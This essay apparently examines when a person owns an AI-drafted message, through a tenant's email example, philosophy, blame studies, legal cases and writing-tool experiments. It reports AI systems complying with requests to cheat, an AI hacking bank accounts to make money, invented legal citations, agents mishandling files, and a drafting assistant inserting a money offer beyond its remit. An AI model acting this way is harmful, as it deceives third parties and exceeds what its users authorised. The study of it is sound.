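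Zindulka and colleagues suggest that people who must rely on memory should do a piece of work entirely alone or entirely with AI, since both gave better source memory than mixing the two. This would be poor advice for most correspondence, because a person who stopped editing in order to remember that the machine wrote everything would have a more accurate memory of a message she had done less to make her own. Keeping the prompts and drafts, or using a tool that displays provenance, records who wrote what without discouraging her from changing the text. If the landlord asked about the plumber's bill in the summer, the saved chat would show the tenant that she had never asked the assistant to offer money, though not whether she had read the offer before she sent it.

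## Answering for a message after it is sent or signed

Suppose the landlord writes in July to ask how much of the plumber's bill the tenant will pay. The saved chat shows that the assistant came up with the offer in her email, but he wants to know whether she meant it, and she has to reply because she sent it. Her feelings about the email don't settle what she can honestly say, since she could feel no attachment to an offer she fully meant, or be fond of an email she had never read closely.

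### Endorsing what one did not choose

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked a similar question about motives. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he compared two drug addicts who both act on a craving. One hates the craving and wants to act on a different desire, while the other is glad of it and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt thought the willing addict had made the craving his own, while the unwilling addict could meaningfully say that the force moving him was not his. Neither man chose the craving, so the difference lies in their attitudes to it.

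A sentence in a draft also appears without the sender choosing it. If Frankfurt's idea carries over, the tenant makes the offer hers by wanting it to be what she says to the landlord, even if she didn't think of it first.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about one's desires is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the person. The objection matters for AI drafts because a persuasive draft could supply a sentence and also cause the person to approve of it. Frankfurt later put more weight on decisive commitment. Watson proposed looking instead at the person's judgements about what is worth doing, which other people can ask her to justify.

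In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. A person can reject the question by saying "I was not aware I was doing that". The tenant could say this about the offer if she had skimmed past it. But the landlord could then ask why she sent an email she hadn't read, and she would owe him an answer.

### Speaking through someone else

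People can also commit themselves through words they have never seen, as Thomas Hobbes explained in *Leviathan* (1651). He called a representative the "actor" and the person represented the "author", because that person "owns" the representative's words. The actor can bind the author, but only within the commission the author gave. Hobbes's author is therefore closer to Goffman's principal, the person whom the words commit, than to Goffman's author.

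Kirk Ludwig gives a similar account of spokespeople in his more recent work on proxy agency. When a spokesperson makes an announcement, the group has announced something, because the group gave her that role and the audience recognises it.

This applies to an assistant that answers the tenant's landlord overnight. A standing instruction to deal with routine mail plausibly covers agreeing on a time for the plumber, but not offering the landlord money. A human representative who was unsure could ask the tenant first, and if she went too far, the tenant could demand an explanation from her. The assistant might produce an explanation too, but it could not take over the obligation to answer for the message, so the tenant would still have to answer the landlord.

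Proxy accounts explain how a person can be answerable for a message they didn't know about, but those accounts don't give the person any reasons for its content.

### Why real ownership has four conditions

To answer the landlord properly, the tenant needs reasons for making the offer. She must also endorse it, since a debater can give reasons for a position she rejects. She can't endorse that particular offer without knowing that it is in the email. Finally, she must have been able to change it, unlike a hostage who agrees with the statement she reads out but whose captors would have made her read it anyway.

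Frankfurt's own work raises a difficulty for the last condition. In 1969 he argued that people can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise. Suppose the tenant's software would secretly restore any sentence she deleted. She reads the draft, agrees with all of it and deletes nothing, so the software never interferes. The email still seems to be hers.

The condition is easier to defend if it extends past sending, because standing behind a message includes correcting or withdrawing it when it turns out to be wrong. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* requires that someone be able to start a withdrawal of research, and adds that a statement of who contributed what cannot do this. The tenant whose software secretly resists changes can stand behind her email as long as she agrees with it. If she changed her mind and the software also blocked her correction,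 she could no longer stand behind it.

### A form, a speech and an apology

| Case | Knows what it says | Could change it | Endorses it | Can give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer signs a car hire form unread | The price and dates | Could usually only refuse | The deal in general | For hiring the car, not for the clauses |
| A press officer reads out a minister's statement | Yes | No | Perhaps | Can report the minister's |
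| A councillor delivers an aide's speech without rehearsing | Only as she says it | Could skip a line | Some of it | For the parts she agrees with |
| A man sends his sister an AI-drafted apology he has read | Yes | Yes | Only if he is sorry | Only if he knows what he did wrong |

The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that someone who signs a standard form agrees specifically to the few terms the parties discussed, and gives blanket assent to any others that are not unreasonable. For example, a customer at a car hire desk chose to hire the car for three days, but he didn't really choose clause 14 of the form, which nobody discussed, although the company may be able to enforce it.

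The councillor has to take in the words as she reads them aloud, but she has only a second or two to decide whether she agrees with each sentence. If she notices a promise she doesn't want to make halfway through saying it, she can correct herself, but the audience has already heard it.

The apology shows that endorsement means different things for different kinds of sentence. In John Searle's theory of speech acts, an assertion expresses a belief, a promise expresses an intention, and an apology expresses regret. The brother could confirm that every statement in the draft is accurate and still not be sorry. He might also be sorry without knowing what for. If the draft includes the line "I made your graduation about me" and his sister asks what he means, he can't answer by pointing to the draft, but he could explain it himself if reading the line had made him see what he had done.

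### Claims that outrun their grounds

A person can own a message and still claim too much credit for writing it. Hong and colleagues call this an "authorship legitimation deficit", which arises when someone takes a specific authorship role without the contribution or experience that the role requires. The requirements can differ between roles, but people must have settled them beforehand.

Their example is a writing workshop that offers two labels. An "editorial contributor" must have directed, selected and substantially revised the text. The author of a "self-expressive essay" must have done the same and also feel that the finished essay is their own. A writer who thoroughly reworked AI passages but feels no ownership fully qualifies for the first label, but if she took the second, she would be claiming an experience she didn't have.

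Hong and colleagues treat responsibility as separate from this diagnosis, so a person can have a deficit and still owe an explanation for the text. They predict that people will more often refuse or qualify a label when it overstates their part, provided they accept the requirements and have little to lose by being honest. Someone whose income depends on the label may keep using it. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test these predictions.

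A deficit and a lack of real ownership can each occur without the other. If the tenant had read, revised and agreed with the whole email, then told a friend "I wrote every word", she would have claimed too much authorship of a message she really owned. Her actual email may have no deficit, because signing a routine letter is hardly a claim of literary authorship, but she doesn't really own the offer in it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) finds a similar gap in AI-assisted peer review and calls it "responsibility without ownership".

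*What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) sets a higher standard for authorship of creative work. The creator's reasons must shape the work as it develops, and she must be able to reject the system's default direction. Making the final choice among the system's outputs is not enough. Cao adds that predicting someone's past preferences is different from responding to her present reasons, since the fact that she used to like blue doesn't explain why she should use it now.

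Someone who reads a finished draft, agrees with it and sends it has probably not done enough to be its author by Cao's standard. That standard is too high for most correspondence, because a sender can come to mean a sentence after the draft is complete.

### An objection from ordinary writing

The four conditions may seem stricter than the standard people meet when they write for themselves. Few people could explain why they ended a letter with "kind regards". They send emails without rereading them, forget within days what they promised, and write things in anger that they don't believe. It would be unfair to condemn someone who used an assistant for lapses we excuse in unaided writers.

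But the conditions apply to both, and human writing doesn't always meet them. A clerk who pastes in an old paragraph without reading it is in the same position as the tenant. Someone who sends a furious email may not endorse it even while typing, and can say afterwards that they shouldn't have written it.

Composing a sentence normally makes the writer aware of what it says, whereas someone who approves a draft learns this only by reading it.

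The objection succeeds against a strict version of the conditions that requires reasons for every phrase. Llewellyn's blanket assent seems good enough for pleasantries, but the conditions matter for sentences a reader might rely on, such as promises, refusals and claims of fact. The boundary isn't sharp. "Please don't worry about the delay" is a courtesy to a friend, but it could be a concession to a landlord who has put off fixing a leaking tap.

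### "It wasn't me"

Some people disown AI-drafted messages after sending them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked.

To protect privacy, language models did most of the reading. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations. A stronger one rated how far the assistant might have distorted users' beliefs, judgements or actions, and looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user expressing regret. Software then grouped similar cases, and a model summarised each group.

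One group contained about 50 instances in which people had sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them to write. According to the summary, these users frequently regretted it immediately, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The quotations in these summaries are illustrative, not verbatim.

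The researchers chose one group of about fifty as an illustration and did not count every regretted message. They found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in a sample of 1.5 million. The true number could be higher, because the method could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it. The models also made mistakes, and some summaries did not match the conversations perfectly.

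The study can't show how often AI-drafted messages lead to regret, because nobody counted the ones people sent and were happy with. It also doesn't compare them with messages people wrote themselves, many of which people also regret, especially those sent to former partners.

The regret is hard to interpret too. "It wasn't me" could mean that the message didn't sound like the sender, that it didn't express what she wanted, or that she shouldn't have to answer for it. The first two can be true even if she should answer for it. Many of these messages led to rejection, blocking or a worse argument, and a sender might not have disowned the same words if they had worked. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* reports that students who used ChatGPT freely similarly tended to take credit for correct answers and hold the AI responsible for errors.

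Still, the remark about intuition suggests that some senders had doubts before they sent the message. They seem to have known what it said and been able to change it, so the missing condition was probably endorsement. Sharma and colleagues give a hypothetical, non-romantic example in which someone who values a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position, she has acted against her beliefs and values even though they haven't changed.

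### Vague instructions and dishonesty

People may also prefer not to know exactly what a machine will do for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with dice in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, whatever the true result. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it.

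| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Gave the program a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. In a second experiment with 801 participants, the results were very similar among those who chose to delegate. Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague instruction makes cheating morally easier because the person never has to spell out the lie.

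The figure for the dial needs some caution because only one of the seven settings counted as honest. People turning it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But Köbis and colleagues report that their main findings held when they analysed the size of the reported rolls instead.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, which is closer to prompting a drafting tool. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. Humans and machines differed more in how often they complied. Across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, four language models carried out roughly 60% to 95% of requests to cheat as much as possible, while human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40%, even though complying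 earned them more. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

None of these tasks involved writing to anyone, but text can hide a lie in the same way. Köbis and colleagues mention a tool whose maker faced sanctions because it turned users' vague guidance into product reviews with specific, false details. Suppose the tenant had asked for "the strongest possible case" and the draft said that the leak had ruined a carpet she never owned. If she avoided reading it closely because she suspected something like that, she would not know about the lie. Her ignorance would count against her real ownership of the sentence, but it would be a poor excuse to give the landlord.

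### Less credit, much the same blame

In 2023, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that using AI should reduce the credit people get for good results more than the blame they get for bad ones. People normally have to show effort or talent, or make a sacrifice, to deserve credit, but they can deserve blame just for being careless. Someone who publishes a machine's work after a quick glance has shown little skill, but is careless enough to deserve blame if the work does harm.

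That argument was philosophical, but Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) then surveyed 1,802 people in four countries for *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*. Participants read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin had written the post without AI, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

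The table shows how many points the ratings changed when Robin used AI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled the comparison with unaided writing there.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −19* | −4 | +11* | +13* |
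| United States | −25* | −7 | +5 | +3 |
| China | −12* | −7 | −3 | +2 |

The results support the asymmetry, since using a standard model reduced the credit Robin received in all three countries but did not significantly reduce the blame in any of them. British participants even blamed Robin more for using AI.

Personalisation recovered most of the lost credit in the United Kingdom and the United States. In China it recovered less than half, and the difference between the two models there was not statistically significant. Some participants explained that the personalised model's post drew on Robin's own earlier work. But Robin only skimmed the post in every version of the story, so personalisation did not give Robin better knowledge of the post's contents. Personalisation can therefore make a text seem more like the sender's own to other people as well as to the sender.

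Other experiments suggest that working with an AI can increase the responsibility people assign to the human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, described a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, without saying which member caused it. Across four studies, none preregistered, participants held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. This was apparently because they saw the AI as less free to decide. The difference appeared even when participants imagined being the human themselves. They may have been less self-serving than the students because taking the blame in an imagined case has no real consequences.

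People do blame the machine when it chooses a harmful method. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user told an AI system to make money and it hacked bank accounts. The 50 participants blamed the system more than the user. People might similarly blame an AI assistant that sends an offensive email overnight, but the recipient would still have to ask the account holder for an explanation or an apology.

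### What a signature does in law

The law generally holds people to documents they sign, even if they haven't read them. In a 1934 English case, a café owner signed an order for a cigarette machine that did not work properly. The small print excluded the seller's liability, and the Court of Appeal enforced it because she had signed. Courts make exceptions for fraud, misrepresentation and some fundamental mistakes about what a document is. In 1978, an Ontario court also refused to enforce a clause in a car hire form, because a company can rely on a signature only when it can reasonably believe the customer agreed to the terms.

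Exceptions like these mainly protect people from documents the other side prepared. They would rarely help someone who sent a letter her own assistant wrote, because the recipient had no part in the wording and may have no reason to doubt it. The tenant is fairly safe anyway, because an offer to discuss sharing a cost, with no sum attached, would not usually create an enforceable promise to pay, though "I will pay half" might.

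Lawyers have a stricter duty when they sign court documents. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports her claims. She can't meet that duty by trusting a draft, and language models sometimes invent cases that look real.

Courts are still penalizing lawyers over false citations generated by AI. On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four cases that an AI had invented. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she had also neglected clients and made false statements to courts, so the penalty was not only for the invented cases. In New York, a federal judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false AI citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the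 lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers were involved in a brief that contained invented authorities. The local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for the errors anyway. The judge found that all three had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. The brief's late arrival may have helped the local lawyer as much as his willingness to answer for it.

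## Drafting tools that keep the writer in charge

The local lawyer in the Delaware case received his brief at the last minute, after other people had written it. Someone who asks an assistant for a complete draft is in a similar position, even if she has all day to read it. Other designs leave her more to decide before the software writes anything, during drafting, or when she reviews the text. Most of them take more of her time or effort, and some make the text feel more like hers without giving her more say in it.

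### Questions before a draft

Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, built ResQ, a tool that drafts email replies from the user's answers to questions. A language model turns each request in an incoming email into a short question with suggested answers. The user picks an answer or types her own, and the model then writes a reply for her to edit.

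Twelve Japanese participants each answered six emails with ResQ, six by prompting an assistant and six without AI. With ResQ, they worked fastest and found the senders' requests easiest to understand. Independent raters thought the ResQ replies were better than the unaided ones, though not reliably better than the prompted ones. But participants felt less in control with ResQ, and less as if they had written the reply. Their rankings of the three methods for authorship were almost unanimous, scoring 0.95 on a scale of agreement from 0 to 1.

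Writers can feel less like authors without having decided any less. Someone who clicks "no" to Thursday has refused it just as much as someone who types a paragraph saying so. But people may not remember much of what they answered with quick clicks. In a five-day field study with eight people, one student sometimes couldn't remember what she and her professor had discussed by email when he asked her about it.

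ResQ's questions cover only what the sender raised, and they elicit the writer's decisions but not her reasons. A tool could also include questions such as "What do you want him to do?", "Why?" and "Is there anything you won't agree to?" The writer would then have her own view to compare with the draft. Miura and colleagues did not test questions like these.

### Making short prompts harder to send

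In their first experiments, Joshi and Vogel used strict word limits to make people write longer prompts, and found that longer prompts increased ownership. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, they tried to encourage long prompts while allowing short ones. The user must fill a gauge before she can send her prompt, and 150 words fill it. If she writes less, she fills the rest by holding down the send button for up to a minute or, in another version, by moving a slider up and down as many as 225 times. With a 15-word prompt, she would have to hold the button for 54 seconds or move the slider 203 times.

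In the first experiment, 29 people used both versions and an ordinary button to request short stories. In the second, 30 others did the same while the software showed them questions about details they could add, such as how the characters' relationship affects the story. The table shows medians, with ownership and effort rated from 0 to 100.

| | Ordinary button | Holding the button | Moving the slider |
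|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 15 words | 35 words | 49 words |
| Ownership | 28 | 41 | 48 |
| Effort | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Prompt length, with questions | 19 words | 155 words | 151 words |
| Ownership, with questions | 40 | 59 | 49 |
| Effort, with questions | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Both versions increased ownership, although participants always used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain some of the difference. The longer prompts gave people some real influence over the stories, because the stories resembled those prompts more closely. But when the questions added more than 100 words to the typical prompt, ownership was not significantly higher than in the first experiment.

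Part of the feeling may have come from the effort itself. One participant said that moving the slider created "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it", although the slider had no effect on the story. In the first experiment, 15 of the 29 participants accepted the delay and held the button down instead of lengthening their short prompts.

The tenant could write 150 words about her tap and still get a draft that offers to share the cost of the plumber. To prevent that, she would need to think about the cost, and a word count gives her no particular reason to.

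### Help on request, one sentence at a time

Once the writer has started, a tool can either wait for her to ask for help or offer suggestions whenever she pauses. Bhat and colleagues found that unrequested suggestions can change what a writer thinks about.

*Who Wrote this?* (2022) tested ready-made replies to work emails and found that people who saw more positive suggestions wrote more positively, especially under time pressure. The study treats this as a loss of agency, but a writer may freely decide that a friendlier tone suits the occasion. Some participants' comments are more revealing because they describe options that a row of suggested replies leaves out. One would have phoned the customer instead, and another saw no need to reply because the customer would call anyway.

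In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), most writers felt strong ownership of their text because, they said, they could write it themselves, did not feel nudged and could ignore suggestions. However, Bhat and colleagues' participants felt much the same, even though the assistant influenced their topics. None of these studies compared requested and unrequested suggestions in otherwise identical tools. The case for offering suggestions only when the writer asks is therefore plausible but largely untested. One drawback is that people may forget help is available.

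The evidence on suggestion length is better, since Dhillon and colleagues found that suggested sentences reduced writers' sense of ownership less than suggested paragraphs did. Shorter suggestions also let the writer decide on each point separately. If the tenant had received her email one sentence at a time, she would have seen the offer to share the cost by itself, and it would have stayed only if she accepted it.

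Writers can still be careless when they decide on each suggestion separately. Zhang and colleagues had writers approve suggestions one at a time, yet several finished drafts contained suggested phrases that were more confident and enthusiastic than the writer's own sentences around them.

### Comments instead of a rewritten text

An assistant can also point out a problem and leave the writer to fix it. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of giving feedback in Microsoft Word. In one, a chat window beside the essay gave long answers that often included rewritten passages. In the other, the same kind of model attached short comments to particular words or sentences. Twenty-two students used each version to revise two essays by other people, one for grammar and style and the other for structure. They had eight minutes for each essay.

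| | Chat | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, grammar and style | 199 | 35 |
| Share of essay changed, grammar and style | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| Words per paste, structure | 186 | 69 |
| Agreement with "I am the main contributor" | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Agreement with "I was in control" (paraphrased) | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Mental demand | 52 | 81 |

One student said of the chat version, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay." In the version with comments, the same student felt they "had to actually think about changes". But when students revised the structure, they changed about as much of the essay in both versions.

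The higher ratings may partly be accurate reports of how much students contributed, rather than signs of a stronger feeling of authorship. A student who pasted in a complete rewrite was not the main contributor. The comments were also shorter, appeared next to the relevant words and usually left more of the writing to the student, and the study can't show which of these differences mattered.

Students spent about the same time on the task with both versions, but the eight-minute limit left little room for a difference. The comments took much more mental effort. Lou and colleagues conclude that the revisions were comparable in quality, but their results include no quality scores. They also didn't test whether students who used comments knew the revised essay better.

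Writers can also merge suggestions into their text by hand. Lehmann and colleagues found that this produced a greater sense of ownership than automatic insertion. Writers who merge a sentence have to find a place for it and usually have to read it, but they can do both without agreeing with it. Reworking the sentence may also make them more likely to remember its idea as their own, so merging by hand works best alongside a record of where the text came from.

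### Showing which words came from the machine

A provenance display shows which words came from the person and which from the machine. In *The HaLLMark Effect*, Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2023) built one into a text editor. Text pasted from the model appears in orange, and the writer can mark in green any passages the model influenced. A pie chart shows each category's share of the text, and a timeline links every prompt to the text that came from it.

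Thirteen published creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a short story with HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another with an ordinary chat assistant. They sent about the same number of prompts in each session, but unaltered AI text made up 3.5% of the average story with HaLLMark, compared with 13.7% with the ordinary assistant. One writer said HaLLMark's display "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine".

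That remark also suggests a problem with the measure. When a writer rewords an orange phrase, HaLLMark counts the new words as hers, so she can lower the machine's share while keeping its ideas, unless she marks the passage in green. The display can't show whether she has thought about what the words mean.

Writers also said they would be more comfortable publishing the HaLLMark story under their own name (4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.4). With so few writers, both averages are imprecise, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (4.15 to 5.69 and 2.00 to 4.76). The question also measures something closer to declared authorship than to felt authorship. A writer might be comfortable using her name because she can prove how little she took from the model, whether or not the story feels like hers.

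Some participants worried about how others would use the display. One feared that readers would nitpick, and another didn't want them to reduce a story to a percentage. Two wanted to be able to turn off the highlighting because it could become distracting.

The display would be less useful for the tenant's email, because the thanks, the good wishes and the offer of money would all be orange, and only "Tuesday" would stand out as hers. She needs to know which sentences commit her to something, and she can't tell that from who wrote them.

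### Recording how a text was made

A contribution record describes how the writer used AI, and she can keep it after the colours have gone. Many disclosure rules accept a sentence such as "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript", which would be true whether the model corrected a comma or wrote the argument. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) suggests describing a document, section or paragraph under three headings: form, generation and evaluation. A fuller version adds intent, control and traceability. The headings are separate because an author may thoroughly review a paragraph that a model generated, or keep a complete log of prompts for a paragraph but do little to review it.

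Evaluation matters most for real ownership, because it concerns what the person did with the machine's text. It is also the hardest part to verify, because software can log that the tenant opened a draft and changed one word, but she would have to report that she only skimmed the rest. If she filled in the record while working, she would at least avoid the source memory errors that people make a week later.

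Xexéo illustrates the proposed scheme with the making of the paper itself, but no experiment has tested it. There is some evidence for DAISY, a related tool that guides academic authors through a disclosure form. Xexéo reports that it can make disclosures more complete without necessarily making authors less comfortable. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini argue that researchers should have to disclose AI use only when it is intentional, significant and relevant to judging the work. By that standard, few people would need to keep a paragraph-by-paragraph record of a routine email.

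### Five patterns from one editor

Zhang and colleagues recommend five design patterns, all of which they built into their own editor.

| Pattern | What the tool does | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Help on request | Suggests text only when the writer asks | Writers may forget the help is there |
| Small suggestions | Offers no more than a sentence at a time | Long or routine texts need many requests |
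| Voice anchoring | Imitates the style of a writing sample | Writers must share private text, and one sample may not suit every reader |
| Persona as coach | Presents the software as an adviser on tone | The role may not suit the task |
| Provenance at the point of decision | Shows a suggestion in grey until the writer accepts it | Accepted text turns black, leaving no visible record |

Their study did not test each pattern separately. Both tasks with AI help used on-request suggestions, the one-sentence limit and grey text, so there was no comparison version without them. The coach appeared only in the cover-letter task. Zhang and colleagues note that ownership fell but did not disappear, and they consider this consistent with the patterns helping. However, ownership might have fallen by the same amount in an editor with none of the patterns. They acknowledge that the patterns are practical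 guidance drawn partly from earlier research, not findings about individual features.

Only style personalisation was randomly assigned, so voice anchoring has the strongest experimental support of the five patterns. But personalisation increased only the feeling of ownership, so a designer who chose patterns by experimental support alone would start with the one that does least for real ownership.

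### Does adding an egg make it yours?

The title of *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor, 2025) comes from one of the 18 writers interviewed for the paper, who recalled a story about 1950s pancake mix that needed only water. In the story, customers felt they were cheating, so the makers told them to add an egg, which was unnecessary but made the pancakes seem homemade.

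Each participant wrote for 15 minutes with one of three assistants. All three continued the story by about a paragraph, but they looked different. One resembled a chat partner and another a magic quill. The third had menus for tone and style and sliders for "creativity" and "verbosity", none of which had any effect on the text.

Some of the six writers who used the third version said the controls made them feel more in charge. One said that being able to change a setting would make a user more confident. Another turned both sliders down, saw no difference and concluded that the sliders didn't do much. For the first writer, the slider gave a sense of control without having a real effect.

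The researchers interviewed only six people, and they did not test token contributions or measure how much ownership each version produced. The writer who told the pancake story did not feel that he owned his text, because it sounded nothing like him. The interviews show that useless controls can make some people feel in control, but not how often this happens or whether the feeling lasts.

They also show that people want to contribute different things. Professional writers tended to care about the words, while the others cared more about the ideas. Several writers judged ownership by effort, and one said he needed to have "sweated it out". Having to move a slider 203 times could meet that demand for effort without giving the writer any influence over the words or the ideas.

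The tenant changed only one word, but her contribution was real because "Tuesday" determines when the plumber comes. Her edit becomes like the unnecessary egg only if it makes her feel she has dealt with the whole message, including the offer she skimmed past.

### What the studies measured

Most of these studies measured how writers felt. They provide much less evidence about whether writers knew what was in the final text or agreed with it.

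| Design | What writers reported feeling | What else the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Questions first (Miura and colleagues) | Less authorship and control | Writers said they understood the incoming email better |
| Costly short prompts (Joshi and Vogel) | More ownership | Stories matched prompts more closely |
| Comments (Lou and colleagues) | More control and a larger contribution | Writers pasted in less text at a time |
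| Provenance display (Hoque and colleagues) | More comfort publishing under their own name, though uncertain | Writers kept less unaltered AI text |
| Controls with no effect (Carrera and colleagues) | More control, for some writers | The controls gave writers no influence |

Questions and useless sliders had opposite effects on people's feelings, and in both cases those feelings did not reliably reflect how much the person had decided. Comments and provenance displays have better support because they also changed what people did with the machine's text. But none of the five studies tested whether participants had noticed and agreed with everything in the finished version. An experimenter could test this by asking writers beforehand what they would refuse to say, putting one such sentence in each draft, and counting how many of those sentences remained in the finished versions under each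 design.

### When the extra work is not worth it

Many messages don't need this much attention. Someone confirming a dental appointment has little to gain from a gauge, a questionnaire or a coloured record of the text. One man in ResQ's field study said his emails had lost their individuality but that he had never meant them to have any. Another participant found that she could reply on days when she would previously have been too tired. If a tool that took more effort had kept her from replying, the extra control over her wording would not have helped her.

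Extra work also affects some people much more than others. Someone who enters ten words a minute would need 15 minutes to write a 150-word prompt, and might be unable to move the slider instead. Comments can be hard on a person writing in her second language, who may understand a polite refusal but struggle to compose one. If the software only flags her sentence as abrupt, she still has to reword it herself, which is what she needed help with.

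The studies provide little evidence about these writers. Twenty of the 22 students in the comment experiment were fluent or native English speakers. Joshi and Vogel's participants all rated their English at the midpoint of the scale or higher, and Zhang and colleagues recruited only in English-speaking countries. Zhang and colleagues do accept that unrequested help may be appropriate for accessibility and routine text, if users can easily turn it off.

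This is a strong objection to making people type more, but a weaker one to asking them what they want. Answering a few well-chosen questions could take a slow typist less time than correcting a bad draft, and a second-language writer could answer in her first language. The software could supply all the wording and still let her decide what to promise or refuse. It could also skip the questions when nobody is likely to rely on anything in the message, though it would sometimes misjudge this.

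### The landlord's email in two designs

Suppose the tenant uses a tool like ResQ. It turns the landlord's email into a question, "Can the plumber come on Thursday?" She chooses "No" and adds "Tuesday is fine". In a box for other requests, she types that the tap has leaked since March. She has decided on the refusal, the new day and the complaint, and the tool writes a polite reply that includes them.

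The landlord didn't mention the cost, so nothing prompts the tool to ask about it. The model might still add an offer to share the bill, and the tenant would have to spot it in a finished email. A stricter version could bar the model from including any promise she hadn't entered. The tool could instead ask whether she wanted to say anything about the cost, but that might prompt an offer she would never have considered otherwise.

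In the second design, she writes first: "Can't do Thursday. Tuesday ok. Tap has leaked since March." In three comments, the assistant suggests thanking the landlord, asks what time on Tuesday would suit her, and suggests offering to discuss the cost. She adds a thank-you and "after ten" but ignores the comment about cost.

She has to write more of the email herself this time, and it is probably less graceful. But it will offer the landlord money only if she writes that offer. If she stops paying attention after the second comment, the email goes out without the offer, whereas in the first design the same lapse could send the offer to the landlord.

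## Making approval before sending a real decision

If the assistant writes the whole email, the tenant's last chance to catch the offer to share the cost is when she looks over the draft before approving it. If she misses it then, the email will go out with an offer that isn't really hers.

### How approval becomes routine

People pay less attention to a prompt that keeps appearing and rarely matters. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the actions are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

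Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and in each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, and commands are harder to read than emails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, with some reports involving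 both.

An email has the opposite problem, because it reads so easily that nothing makes the reader stop. The tenant's draft offers money in the same pleasant tone it uses for good wishes. Missing content is even harder to notice. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, points out that catching an omission means recognising what is absent. If the assistant had left out the date the leak began, the email would still have read well.

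The interface also makes it easier to approve a draft than to change it, since approval takes one click. Users can even make approval automatic, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An assistant that asked less often after a run of approvals could therefore be relying on approvals that users gave without thinking.

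All of this gets worse as the number of drafts grows. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each of 60 drafts a day needs half an hour just to approve mail.

### How much people change before they approve

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied security analysts who received AI drafts of the reports that close their cases. In 59 of 108 reports, they kept at least 95% of the draft. In 28, they kept less than 75%, and a score of about 50% meant that the analyst had started again. Analysts seldom made moderate edits. When they used part of a draft, they most often left the analysis alone and deleted the recommended action, which suggests they were looking at the part that told somebody to do something.

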